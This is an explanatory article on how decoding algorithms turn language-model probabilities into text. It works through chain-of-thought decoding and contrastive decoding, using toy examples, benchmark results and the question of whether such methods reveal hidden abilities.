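# Decoding algorithms and the hidden abilities of language models

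## How a language model's probabilities become text

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word, digit or punctuation mark. A separate rule, called the decoding algorithm, uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop repeats until the algorithm picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. Chatbots produce every answer with some version of this loop.

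*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines decoding as the procedures that turn a model's output distributions into finished sequences while the model is in use. Training, by contrast, changes the model's weights (the learned numbers inside it), and prompt engineering changes the input text. For a long time, researchers designed decoding algorithms to produce fluent, varied text. More recently, they have presented algorithms that raise a model's scores on reasoning or factual questions without changing its weights. Some of these researchers conclude that the model could already do the task and that ordinary decoding hid the ability. Whether they are right depends on how decoding works.

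### From scores to probabilities

A model has a fixed vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step it computes a raw score for every one of them, the logit. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function named softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. For a token v with logit z(v):

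p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. An exponential is also never zero, so softmax leaves every token with some probability, however tiny.

The chain rule of probability extends this from one token to a whole text. Given a prompt x, the probability of an answer y made of n tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier ones in place:

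p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. A 100-token answer in which every token had a probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so hardly any single long text is likely. A model is "likely to answer correctly" when the probabilities of all the different texts ending in the correct answer add up to a large number.

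### One distribution under four rules

A toy model receives the question "A shop has 3 boxes of 8 pens and sells 5 pens. How many are left?" The answer is 19. The model has only five possible first tokens, with the invented logits below. "24" is the number of pens before the sale. Both "3" ("3 × 8 = 24, and 24 − 5 = 19") and "Let" ("Let us count the pens first") open a calculation.

| First token | Logit | Probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.8 |
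|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.31 | 0.50 | 0.734 | 0.348 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 19 | 2.61 | 0.25 | 0.183 | 0.246 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 0.15 | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 1.34 | 0.07 | 0.014 | 0.130 | 0 | 0 |
| Let | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.085 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is "24". If the most probable continuation after "24" is "pens", greedy decoding gets this question wrong every time. According to Wang and colleagues, its main drawback is that it can miss high-probability words that come after a lower-probability one. It is still common, and Google used it in its report on the Gemini models.

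The alternative is to draw a token at random according to the probabilities, with temperature controlling how random the draw is. Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, write the rule as softmax(z/T), which means dividing every logit by the temperature T and then applying softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 widens the gap between the most likely token and the rest, raising the probability of "24" from 0.50 to 0.734. A temperature of 2 flattens the distribution and nearly triples the probability of "Let". As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so a low setting helps when the most likely token starts a good answer and hurts when it starts a bad one, as in the toy example.

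Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the others to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. With k = 2, only "24" and "19" remain. GPT-2 used this rule in 2019, with good results in story writing. Its weakness is that k stays the same at every step. A small k excludes most of the reasonable words when the model spreads its probability over hundreds of them, yet the same k includes words that make no sense when one word is almost certain.

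Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens kept can vary. With p = 0.8, "24" and "19" add up to only 0.75, so the set also includes "3", which brings the total to 0.90.

Both rules in the table are forms of truncation, which makes some tokens impossible, whereas temperature only makes them rarer. This difference matters for hidden abilities. Under either rule, the toy model can never begin with "Let", so it can't produce any correct answer that starts that way.

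In practice, samplers combine the rules, applying temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. The Chinese company Alibaba recommends a temperature of 0.6, a k of 20 and a p of 0.95 for its Qwen3 models when they reason before answering. In the toy example, those settings give "24" a probability of 0.69, "19" 0.22 and "3" 0.09, and rule out the other two. The order matters because a p of 0.95 would have kept "8" too if temperature had not been applied first.

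Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, called beams. At each step it extends every beam with possible next tokens and keeps the most probable results. Suppose "pens" follows "24" with probability 0.4 and follows "19" with probability 0.9. The text "24 pens" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, while "19 pens" has 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Greedy decoding commits to "24" at the first step, whereas beam search with two beams compares both texts and returns "19 pens". It may still miss the most probable text overall, because that text may start with a token that falls outside the beams, and a more probable text can easily be a worse one. According to Wang and colleagues, beam search suits translation and summarisation, where the length of the output is roughly predictable, but does worse in open-ended writing, where it tends to repeat itself.

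### Models, answers and scores

A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly from the internet and books. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests, and a reasoning model has also been trained to work through problems at length before answering. This extra training changes the probabilities themselves, so the tuned version may show by default behaviour that takes an unusual decoder to find in the base model.

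A chain of thought is the working a model writes before its answer. It affects decoding because each of its tokens becomes part of the text the model uses to compute its next probabilities. For example, the answer "19" may be improbable straight after the question but almost certain after "24 − 5 =".

A decoding algorithm that produces several answers to one question needs a rule for selecting one. Majority vote, which many papers call self-consistency, returns the most common final answer. Best-of-N generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which may come from a separate model, a set of software tests or the model's own probabilities. Pass@k measures the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Computing it requires the answer key, so it cannot serve as a selection rule.

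Five benchmarks, or standard test sets, recur in the experiments:

- GSM8K: about 8,500 school arithmetic problems in words, each needing a few steps.
- MATH500: 500 competition mathematics problems, a sample from a larger collection named MATH.
- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, where guessing scores about 25%. Most papers use its 198-question "Diamond" subset.
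- HumanEval: 164 short programming tasks in Python, scored by running the program against tests. HumanEval+ adds more tests to the same tasks.
- TruthfulQA: 817 questions on which people often repeat a popular falsehood.

GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA are usually scored only on the final answer. A correct answer reached through faulty reasoning gets full marks, so a higher score does not by itself show better reasoning.

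### What it would mean for an ability to be hidden

After training, a language model's weights fix the probability of every possible text after every possible prompt. The decoding algorithm determines which of those texts the model outputs. An ability can therefore be present in the probabilities without appearing in the usual output.

In the toy model, suppose every text that starts with "19", "3" or "Let" ends at the right answer, and no text that starts with "8" does. Suppose also that texts that start with "24" are right only when they continue with "− 5 = 19", which happens 35% of the time. The total probability of a correct answer is then 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 0.6. With the same weights, greedy decoding scores zero on this question, a single draw at temperature 1 is right about 60% of the time, and a majority vote over many draws is right almost every time.

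That example is easy because ordinary sampling finds the answer more than half the time. From here on, "standard sampling" means greedy decoding or random draws at ordinary temperatures, with or without top-k or top-p. A "latent capability" is an ability that the weights support but that seldom or never appears under standard sampling. Claims about latent capabilities in this stricter sense are the ones that deserve scrutiny.

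A model needs more than a nonzero probability of producing the correct text to count as having an ability. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every text has some probability, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. Even a model that picked uniformly at random from 100,000 tokens would produce a given 50-token solution about once in 10²⁵⁰ attempts. The word "ability" stops being apt somewhere between that probability and the toy model's 60%, and where to draw the line is partly a philosophical question.

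A correct answer must also be recognized as correct. Anyone with the answer key can get correct answers from a very poor model by sampling until one appears, but the knowledge then comes from the key. For each algorithm, we therefore need to know how much probability the model already gave to correct answers under the same prompt, and how much the algorithm itself contributed through extra computation, a second model, or a selection rule that carries its own information.

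The answer depends heavily on what the algorithm does, and it can do three different things.

A decoding algorithm can reweight the next tokens, changing their probabilities before the draw. Temperature and truncation are simple cases, and more elaborate algorithms subtract one set of logits from another. Reweighting can hide an ability as well as reveal one. Luo and Chen tested a rule that bans 17 words that tend to begin another round of checking, such as "wait" and "however", by subtracting 100 from their logits. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, normally scores 72.2% on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Under the ban, its score fell by 14.4 points, or 13 fewer correct answers in 90 runs. The sample is small, but the drop is well beyond what they attribute to chance.

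Reweighting can also bring in outside information. In Luo and Chen's method, a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, processes the large model's working twice, once with an instruction to be brief and once with an instruction to double-check everything. The method multiplies the difference between the two sets of logits by five and adds the result to the large model's logits. Across seven benchmarks, the working became 31% shorter and accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which they treat as no change. The method can choose only among tokens in the large model's top-p set, so every token in the output was already reasonably probable under that model, but the push towards brevity came from the smaller one.

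An algorithm can instead leave the probabilities unchanged and generate different candidates. It might sample a hundred answers rather than the usual one, or force the model to start from its fifth most probable token. If a correct solution then appears without further help, that is fairly direct evidence that the weights support it. The strength of this evidence depends on how many candidates it took and how improbable the forced token was.

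The remaining possibility is to select among existing candidates, by majority vote or best-of-N. Selection adds no new text, so it can raise a score only as far as the candidates allow, a limit that pass@k measures. A majority vote uses only the model's own answers, but a selection rule that runs software tests or consults a stronger model may use information that the original model lacks, so any gain is at least partly due to the rule.

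Real algorithms often mix these. Beam search, for instance, generates partial texts and selects among them at every step.

### How developers run models in 2026

A claim that a decoder beats standard sampling should be tested against a fair baseline, and the normal way to run a model has changed. Users of open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights, can still choose the decoding method. Qwen3 comes with the recommended settings described above, but anyone who downloads it can read every logit at every step and apply any decoding rule.

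Hosted models, which run on a company's own servers, used to offer much of the same control. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, still lists the options: a temperature between 0 and 2, top-p, a bias that developers can add to the logit of any chosen token, up to 128 answers per request, and the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Support varies by model, according to the page, and the newest models have dropped most of these options. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the log-probability options from their requests unless they set "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons, to none. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but the stronger GPT-6 Astra does not. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to the flagship models of November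 2026, lists the same options as unsupported without exception, which leaves the sampling rule to OpenAI. It suggests starting at medium reasoning effort.

Anthropic also restricts sampling settings. On Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, a request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default returns an error, and Anthropic recommends steering the model through the prompt instead. Claude Fable 5 has the same restriction. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add that these settings can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, the small, fast model it launched on 7 October. Token probabilities are also hard to obtain. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers calls to Claude through OpenAI's software, states that the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and logit biases and returns only one answer at a time.

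Google has moved more gradually. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommended leaving Gemini 3 Pro's temperature at its default of 1.0. In a blog post about Google's migration guide, the software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that two later models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, accept requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k but ignore those settings.

Many papers on decoding use greedy decoding as a baseline for a new algorithm, but the makers of Qwen3 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest other settings for those models. An algorithm that beats greedy decoding may therefore do no better than an ordinary random sample, or a vote over several. Anthropic also notes that a temperature of 0, which makes decoding greedy, never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models.

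Withholding probabilities also limits who can do the experiments. An outside researcher can still send GPT-6.2 the same question a hundred times and take a majority vote, since that requires only the text of the answers. But reweighting its tokens, or branching from its fifth most probable first word, requires probabilities that OpenAI does not release. To run experiments of that kind, a researcher must either use an open-weight model or work at the company that holds the weights.

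## Branching at the first token: chain-of-thought decoding

In the toy model above, only "3" and "Let" start a calculation, and greedy decoding picks neither because "24" is more probable. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found the same pattern in real base models. Given only a question, the models usually answered immediately, and often wrongly, but some less probable first tokens led to a worked solution. They based chain-of-thought decoding on this finding. They argue that base models can already reason through many tasks and that greedy decoding hides this ability.

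### The algorithm

The model receives only the question, labelled "Q:", and then "A:" as a cue to answer. From there the algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the probabilities of the first token and take the ten most probable tokens.
2. Force each of these tokens in turn as the start of an answer and continue greedily, which produces ten complete texts, or paths.
3. Find the final answer in each path, for example the last number.
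4. Score how confidently the model produced that answer.
5. Return the answer from the highest-scoring path. Alternatively, add up the scores of all paths that share an answer and return the answer with the highest total.

The confidence score is the average gap between the two most probable tokens at each position of the answer:

Δ = (1/n) × Σ (p₁(t) − p₂(t))

The sum covers only the n tokens of the final answer, not the rest of the path. At each token t, p₁(t) is the highest probability in the model's distribution and p₂(t) the second highest, given all the text before it. Suppose the answer is a two-digit number, with top probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03 for the first digit and 0.99 and 0.01 for the second. The score is then (0.92 + 0.98) / 2 = 0.95.

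Wang and Zhou asked PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model from 2023, whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. They print six of the ten paths:

| Rank of first token | Path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year. | 0.117 |
| 2 | Even | 0.207 |
| 3 | Odd | 0.198 |
| 4 | 1964, an even year. | 0.949 |
| 5 | He was born in an even year. | 0.0 |
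| 8 | Cage was born in 1964, an even year. | 0.978 |

Cage was born in 1964, so the greedy answer is wrong. The two paths that mention the year score much higher than the others, so the algorithm answers "even". Once a path contains "1964", the model only has to classify that number as even or odd.

The weighted vote in step 5 can give a different answer from a plain majority vote, as a GSM8K question about glasses shows. A shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price, so the correct total is $64. Of the five paths in the paper, four end in $60, with scores between 0.029 and 0.058. The fifth, from the tenth-ranked token, works through the arithmetic and reaches $64 with a score of 0.994. A majority vote over these paths returns $60, but the weighted vote returns $64 because the scores of the four wrong paths add up to only 0.177.

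### Why forcing a start can help

Suppose a model starts to reason about a question 4% of the time and is then right 90% of the time. Otherwise it answers directly and is right 20% of the time. Plain sampling is therefore right 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2 = 22.8% of the time. Forcing the model to start by reasoning could raise that to 90% without changing any of its probabilities for later tokens.

Drawing more samples is an inefficient substitute for branching. Ten draws include at least one reasoning start only about 34% of the time, and even then a majority vote would usually favor the direct answers. Branching finds the reasoning start every time if its first token is among the ten most probable.

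Even when one of the ten branches reasons, nearly all of the possible gain depends on identifying that branch. If the other nine answer directly, with the same success rates as before, a branch picked at random is right (0.9 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 = 27% of the time, which is barely better than plain sampling.

The 90% figure also applies to only one question. Across a whole benchmark, a model might start reasoning on its own mostly on questions that suit it, and forcing it to start the same way on other questions could work less well.

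### Results on base models

Wang and Zhou's GSM8K results cover two base models, with and without the added instruction "Let's think step by step". One of them, Mistral-7B, is a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Every method with multiple paths uses ten.

| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote | 12.9% | 40.6% |
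| Chain-of-thought decoding, best path | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding, weighted vote | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| Greedy decoding with the instruction | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Majority vote with the instruction | 39.4% | 85.3% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding with the instruction, best path | 40.2% | 78.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding with the instruction, weighted vote | 48.4% | 87.0% |

Without the instruction, chain-of-thought decoding multiplies the greedy score by about 2.5 on Mistral-7B and 1.8 on PaLM-2 Large. A majority vote over samples takes about as much compute but gains much less. Wang and Zhou attribute this to the models' strong tendency to answer directly, which makes most samples open in much the same way. On Mistral-7B, greedy decoding also did better than beam search, which scored 6.7%, and single answers sampled with top-k, top-p or a temperature of 0.7, which scored between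 4.9% and 7.5%.

Other researchers have reproduced the gain. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GCoT-Decoding*, measured a rise from 10.5% to 21.9% on Mistral-7B and from 17.9% to 36.3% on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and Xu (2025), in *ThoughtProbe*, measured a rise from 11.9% to 25.8% on Mistral-7B. The advantage over a majority vote is less certain. On Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, ordinary sampling already produced the worked solutions, and Wang and Xu found that a majority vote scored 25.0%, compared with 23.1% for chain-of-thought decoding and 5.7% for greedy decoding.

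Wang and Zhou used synthetic tasks to vary the difficulty while keeping the type of problem fixed, and the gains were uneven. In one task, several people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and PaLM-2 Large has to say whether it is still heads up. Accuracy rose from 70% to 94% with two people, but only from 53% to 57% with three and from 48% to 55% with four. Guessing would score about 50%, and with 100 questions per level, the gains with three and four people could be chance. On chains of statements about who lies and who tells the truth, accuracy similarly rose by 11 points with three statements, but by only four or five points with more.

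Arithmetic expressions were an exception, since the gain stayed large as they became harder. On the hardest set, accuracy rose from 0% to 16%, and on a slightly easier one from 8% to 35%. The scores remained low in part because the model tended to calculate from left to right and ignore the order of operations.

On sports understanding, where the model judges whether a sentence such as "Carson Wentz took to the ice" is plausible, accuracy fell from 58.8% to 58.0%. Luo and colleagues later found a gain of seven points on this task with Gemma-7B, a gain of one point with Mistral-7B and a slight loss with Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the paths that Wang and Zhou print are reasonable but don't match the official answer. For example, when asked whether a baseball player could earn a trip to the penalty box, the model answered in its top path that he could if he was playing hockey.

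Wang and Zhou report that the model could usually produce a correct derivation when the solution took one or two steps, but began to struggle at three. They connect this to how common such problems are in the training text. This suggests that branching recovers short, familiar derivations but does little for a model that cannot keep track of a longer one.

### Generating paths and choosing among them

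Chain-of-thought decoding changes two things at once: it generates unusual paths, and it applies an unusual selection rule. Wang and Zhou separated them by applying several rules to the same ten paths from PaLM-2 Large, on 100 GSM8K questions:

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy path | 44% |
| Highest total probability | 37% |
| Highest probability, normalised for length | 51% |
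| Highest answer confidence | 72% |

At least 72 of the 100 questions therefore had a correct path among the ten, but ranking the paths by total probability selected a correct one for only 37. Since longer texts are less probable, that ranking favours short, direct answers. Normalising for length corrects some of this bias but still scored 21 points lower than ranking by answer confidence. On the birth-year task the gap was wider, at 57% against 95%. Most of the benefit of branching therefore depends on the confidence score.

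A test on factual questions separates generation from selection more sharply. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) made 16 open-weight models begin with the first token of the correct answer, then let them continue greedily. On English questions whose answers have at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which the correct first token had ranked second to fifth, and fewer than a third of those in which it had ranked below the top thousand.

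The forced token gives away part of the answer, so the experiment overstates the models' knowledge. Sok and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing correct starts outside a model's own top candidates with wrong starts of the same type and prior probability. The models continued the correct starts more confidently. They could also solve most of the corrected questions through their own sampled reasoning. But searching over possible first characters without the answer key hardly improved accuracy, because the models rated their own wrong starts higher.

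### What the confidence score detects

A high score could mean that the answer is correct, or only that the model has written working that leads up to it. The Cage example suggests that the working strongly affects the score. Four of the six printed paths give the correct answer, but two of those don't mention a year and score only 0.207 and 0.0, and every wrong path scores above 0.0. The score measures how strongly the preceding text determines the answer. After "84/12 =", only one number is probable, whether or not 84 was the right number to divide.

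Wang and Zhou checked the first 100 GSM8K questions by hand and found that 88% of the highest-scoring paths contained a chain of thought. Accuracy on these questions was 72%, so if both counts describe the same run, at least 16 of the paths with a chain of thought gave a wrong answer.

Luo and colleagues compared the scores of correct and incorrect paths on 100 GSM8K questions that the most probable path got wrong. Eight of the paths from the second-ranked token were correct, with an average score of 0.73, while the 92 incorrect ones averaged 0.09. Forty-four of the paths from the tenth-ranked token were correct and averaged 0.62, against 0.20 for the incorrect ones. The score clearly separates correct from incorrect paths in this sample, but the incorrect group probably includes many direct answers, so these averages don't show how well the score separates a sound derivation from a faulty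 one.

Wang and Zhou print ten paths for a question about selling eggs. One path miscalculated (16 - 3 - 4) x 2 as $20 instead of $18 and scored 0.561. One of the correct paths scored only 0.584, while the other three scored above 0.9. The weighted vote easily chose $18 because four paths agreed on it. Agreement among paths may protect against a confident mistake better than any single score does, though this is only one example.

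Research on other models gives more reason for caution. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model that handles images and text reasoned and answered repeatedly, with its earlier answers still in view. After one round, its confidence approached certainty without a matching gain in accuracy. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that reasoning before answering makes language models more confident, especially when they are wrong.

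Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models' confidence matched their accuracy better in 33 of 36 settings. They attribute this to habits such as backtracking and trying alternatives, which a base model's short derivations rarely include, so the result is weak evidence about the top-two gap in PaLM-2.

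The score also depends on which part of the output is taken as the answer. The usual rule takes the last number or the last "yes" or "no". When Luo and colleagues instead prompted the model to restate its answer, accuracy on GSM8K and another set of arithmetic problems often fell back towards the greedy score, and accuracy on sports understanding dropped by 5 to 12 points. The weights and the paths stayed the same, so what looks like a property of the model partly reflects how the researcher reads its output.

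### The comparison with a prompt

The success of a simple prompt is a strong objection to calling the ability hidden. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised PaLM-2 Large's arithmetic accuracy from 34.8% to 75.1% with a single greedy answer. Chain-of-thought decoding reached 64.1% with ten paths, which take about ten times as much computation to generate.

On Mistral-7B, by contrast, the decoder scored higher, at 25.1% against 17.5% for the instruction. That advantage did not hold up in Wang and Xu's tests, where the instruction scored 26.2% on GSM8K and the decoder 25.8%. On MultiArith, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, the instruction led by more than ten points.

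Wang and Zhou reply that prompts add human guidance. A prompt may break the task into parts, encourage a longer answer or teach a procedure, and it is hard to tell these effects apart. They think decoding from the question alone is a truer test of what the model can do by itself. They also suggest that on ordinary problems prompts mostly make existing reasoning paths the most likely ones, which fits their claim that the model already had the ability.

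The reply is convincing for prompts that contain worked examples. On the lying and truth-telling task, for instance, standard examples show the model how to keep track of each person's status, and Wang and Zhou found that the model mostly copied this pattern. The reply is less convincing for "Let's think step by step", which contains no arithmetic and no method. That instruction conveys only that the answer should include steps, and a selection rule that 88% of the time picks a path with written-out steps introduces much the same preference.

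The decoder involves human choices too. Wang and Zhou chose how to locate the answer for each type of task, and they discarded paths that were empty, ran to the length limit or ended in a question mark. For Mistral-7B they also removed paths that resembled passages of training text. These interventions are modest, but they were designed by people who knew what a good answer looks like.

The two approaches partly overlap. On PaLM-2 Large, a weighted vote over branches beat an ordinary majority vote by 23.5 points without the instruction, but by only 1.7 points with it. On Mistral-7B, the advantage with the instruction was still nine points, so branching contributed something there that the instruction did not.

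### Why the gain shrinks after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning often includes many worked solutions, which make the tokens that open a solution more probable. Wang and Zhou's results on Mistral-7B fit this explanation. On GSM8K, the method added 15.2 points to the base model and 7.0 to the tuned version, which already scored 31.2% with greedy decoding. On birth years, the gain was 31.0 points for the base model and 11.3 for the tuned version.

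Branching on lower-ranked first tokens also helped the tuned models less. In the base models, accuracy generally kept rising as the number of branches grew, which suggests that many good paths began with low-ranked tokens. Tuning had moved most of those tokens into the top few. On GSM8K, chain-of-thought decoding brought the base PaLM-2 Large model to 63.2%, close to the tuned version's 67.8%, so in this case search could provide much of the accuracy gain that came from tuning.

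Tuning did not remove the problem everywhere. On MultiArith the gain fell only slightly, from 31.4 points to 28.7. The tuned Mistral-7B still sometimes answered first and explained afterwards. In one case it began with "16" and then wrote a derivation influenced by that answer.

### Later branching methods

Wang and Zhou branched only at the first token because later branches produce less varied paths. A path that starts with a wrong number seldom reaches the right answer. They noted that the best place to branch depends on the task, and later researchers have looked for better ones.

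Luo and colleagues' method takes first tokens from spread-out ranks (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) because they had found that the most probable ones often lead to nearly the same mistake. For example, a model asked to classify three historical wars gave wrong labels such as "diplomatic initiatives" when it started from the first-, second-, third- or fifth-ranked token, and the correct label when it started from the eighth. The method also looks for the first sharp dip in token probability along a path, steps back and tries alternatives from there. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, such a dip occurred in about 28% of questions, and branching there corrected a wrong greedy answer in 36.5% of those cases.

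The method scored higher than the original on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B (41.7% against 36.3%) and lower with Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Its main advantage was on questions with free-form answers, which it groups by meaning because exact matching fails. Its confidence score gives longer reasoning more weight by design.

*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's confidence to choose later branching points. On competition mathematics, the most common branching tokens were variables, digits and operators such as "=" and "−". The tokens that matter in a hard derivation may therefore be very different from the opening tokens that matter in a school arithmetic problem.

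ThoughtProbe, Wang and Xu's method, replaces the confidence score with a trained classifier. The classifier uses the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text, to estimate whether a partial answer looks like good step-by-step reasoning. The search starts with ten first tokens, keeps the three most promising branches, and repeats the process twice more after short stretches of text. It then completes the surviving branches greedily and adds up the classifier's scores for each final answer.

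On GSM8K this raised Mistral-7B to 38.2%, about 12 points above chain-of-thought decoding. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the classifier adds information from outside the model. In the method's first version, Wang and Xu trained the classifier to separate correct answers of more than 30 tokens from incorrect answers of fewer than 30, which requires the answer key to the training questions. In a later version, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the examples. In both versions, part of the improvement could come from knowledge of what correct solutions look like.

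In the paper's own comparison, the classifier's final scores picked answers about as well as a simple majority vote over the same candidates. The vote scored 39.2%, one point more than the classifier. The correct answer appeared among the candidates for 85.4% of questions, so the classifier's selection missed more than half of the correct answers available. On the two smaller models, the classifier beat the vote by only one or two points. It may still have helped by steering the search towards better candidates, which this comparison doesn't measure.

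### Models that reason by default

Current models usually write out their reasoning without any encouragement, which removes the original reason for branching. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured how much the first token still matters by forcing each of the 20 most probable first tokens on GSM8K questions. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, the top token had a probability of 99.5%, but the choice of first token hardly affected accuracy, which was 96.66% from the top token and 96.63% from the twentieth.

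In the base version of the same model, by contrast, accuracy fell from 70.0% with the most probable first token to 55.3% with the twentieth. This is consistent with Wang and Zhou, since a branch that is worse on average may still solve questions that the greedy path misses. But a selection rule has to find those cases among many poorer paths.

Kim and No also show why a higher temperature cannot replace branching. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the twentieth most likely first token had a probability of about 1 in 77,000. Even at a temperature of 2, eight draws would include it only about 1.4% of the time, and that temperature would also disturb every later step. They use branching during training to vary the attempts a model learns from, which raised average scores on harder mathematics by three to five points in three models. The trained models used ordinary decoding, so the gain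 came from their new weights.

The first token can still determine how long a reasoning model thinks. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied small models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Solutions that opened with "Okay" or "Alright" ran much longer than those that opened with "To" or "First". The researchers then replaced only the first token of a partly written solution and kept the next 199 tokens unchanged. In the smallest model, changing an opening typical of long solutions to "To" cut the remaining reasoning on GSM8K from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. The effect appears to pass through a few later positions, since blocking their access to the first token reduced the difference in length by 51% to 96%.

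The opening can affect accuracy more on other tasks. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, tested the same family of models and found that the opening changed accuracy by up to 20% on mathematics benchmarks. When asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, one model answered 116 by default, but when forced to start with "Okay", it checked its work and reached the correct answer, 146. More reasoning was not always better. A smaller model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when it started with "The", but when it started with "Okay", its reasoning led it to answer Thessaloniki.

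Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training suppresses alternative ways of reasoning without erasing them. They fine-tuned two small models on worked solutions until pass@k began to fall, then sampled the first token uniformly from the eight most probable. This recovered much of the pass@k lost under default decoding. They report that it also beats raising the temperature, but the advantage is clear mainly early in training. At the final checkpoint, where pass@k had fallen most, pass@8 was 73% with uniform first-token sampling and 72% at a temperature of 1.3 in one model, and 48% and 46% in the other. With 64 attempts per question, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other.

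## Subtracting a weaker model's predictions: contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding uses a second, weaker model to change the strong model's probabilities at every step, whereas chain-of-thought decoding forces one unusual token and then leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The strong model (the "expert") and the weak one (the "amateur") process the same text, and the algorithm favours tokens that are much more probable under the expert than under the amateur.

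*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to improve stories and articles, not reasoning. Language models tend to repeat themselves when a decoder searches for the most probable text, and small models do this more than large ones. On Wikipedia passages, the larger model (the expert) gave repetitive text an average log-probability of −0.79 per token and human writing −3.20. Subtracting the log-probability from the smaller model (the amateur) reversed the order, with repetitive text scoring 0.21 and human writing 0.62.

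### The scoring rule and the mask

Li and colleagues scored each token by the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a setting, β, for the strength of the subtraction. For a token v with logit e(v) under the expert and a(v) under the amateur, the new logit is:

s(v) = (1 + β) × e(v) − β × a(v)

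In terms of probabilities, this is equivalent to:

p(v) ∝ p_E(v) × (p_E(v) / p_A(v))^β

At β = 0 the amateur has no influence. As β grows, the ratio of the two models' probabilities matters more and the rule approaches the original one. If the two models are identical, the ratio is 1 for every token and the expert's probabilities don't change.

Before scoring, the algorithm masks out every token whose probability under the expert is less than α times that of the expert's top token. Both papers set α to 0.1.

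The table below applies the rule to three tokens with invented probabilities. The rest of the expert's probability is spread thinly over other tokens. The last two columns show the expert's probability multiplied by the ratio raised to the power β, before rescaling.

| Token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
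| C | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 10 |

Greedy decoding with the expert alone picks A. At β = 0.5, B overtakes A because the amateur gives B much less probability than the expert does. At β = 1, C would win easily without the mask, although the expert gives it only a 1% chance. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the mask excludes C and B wins.

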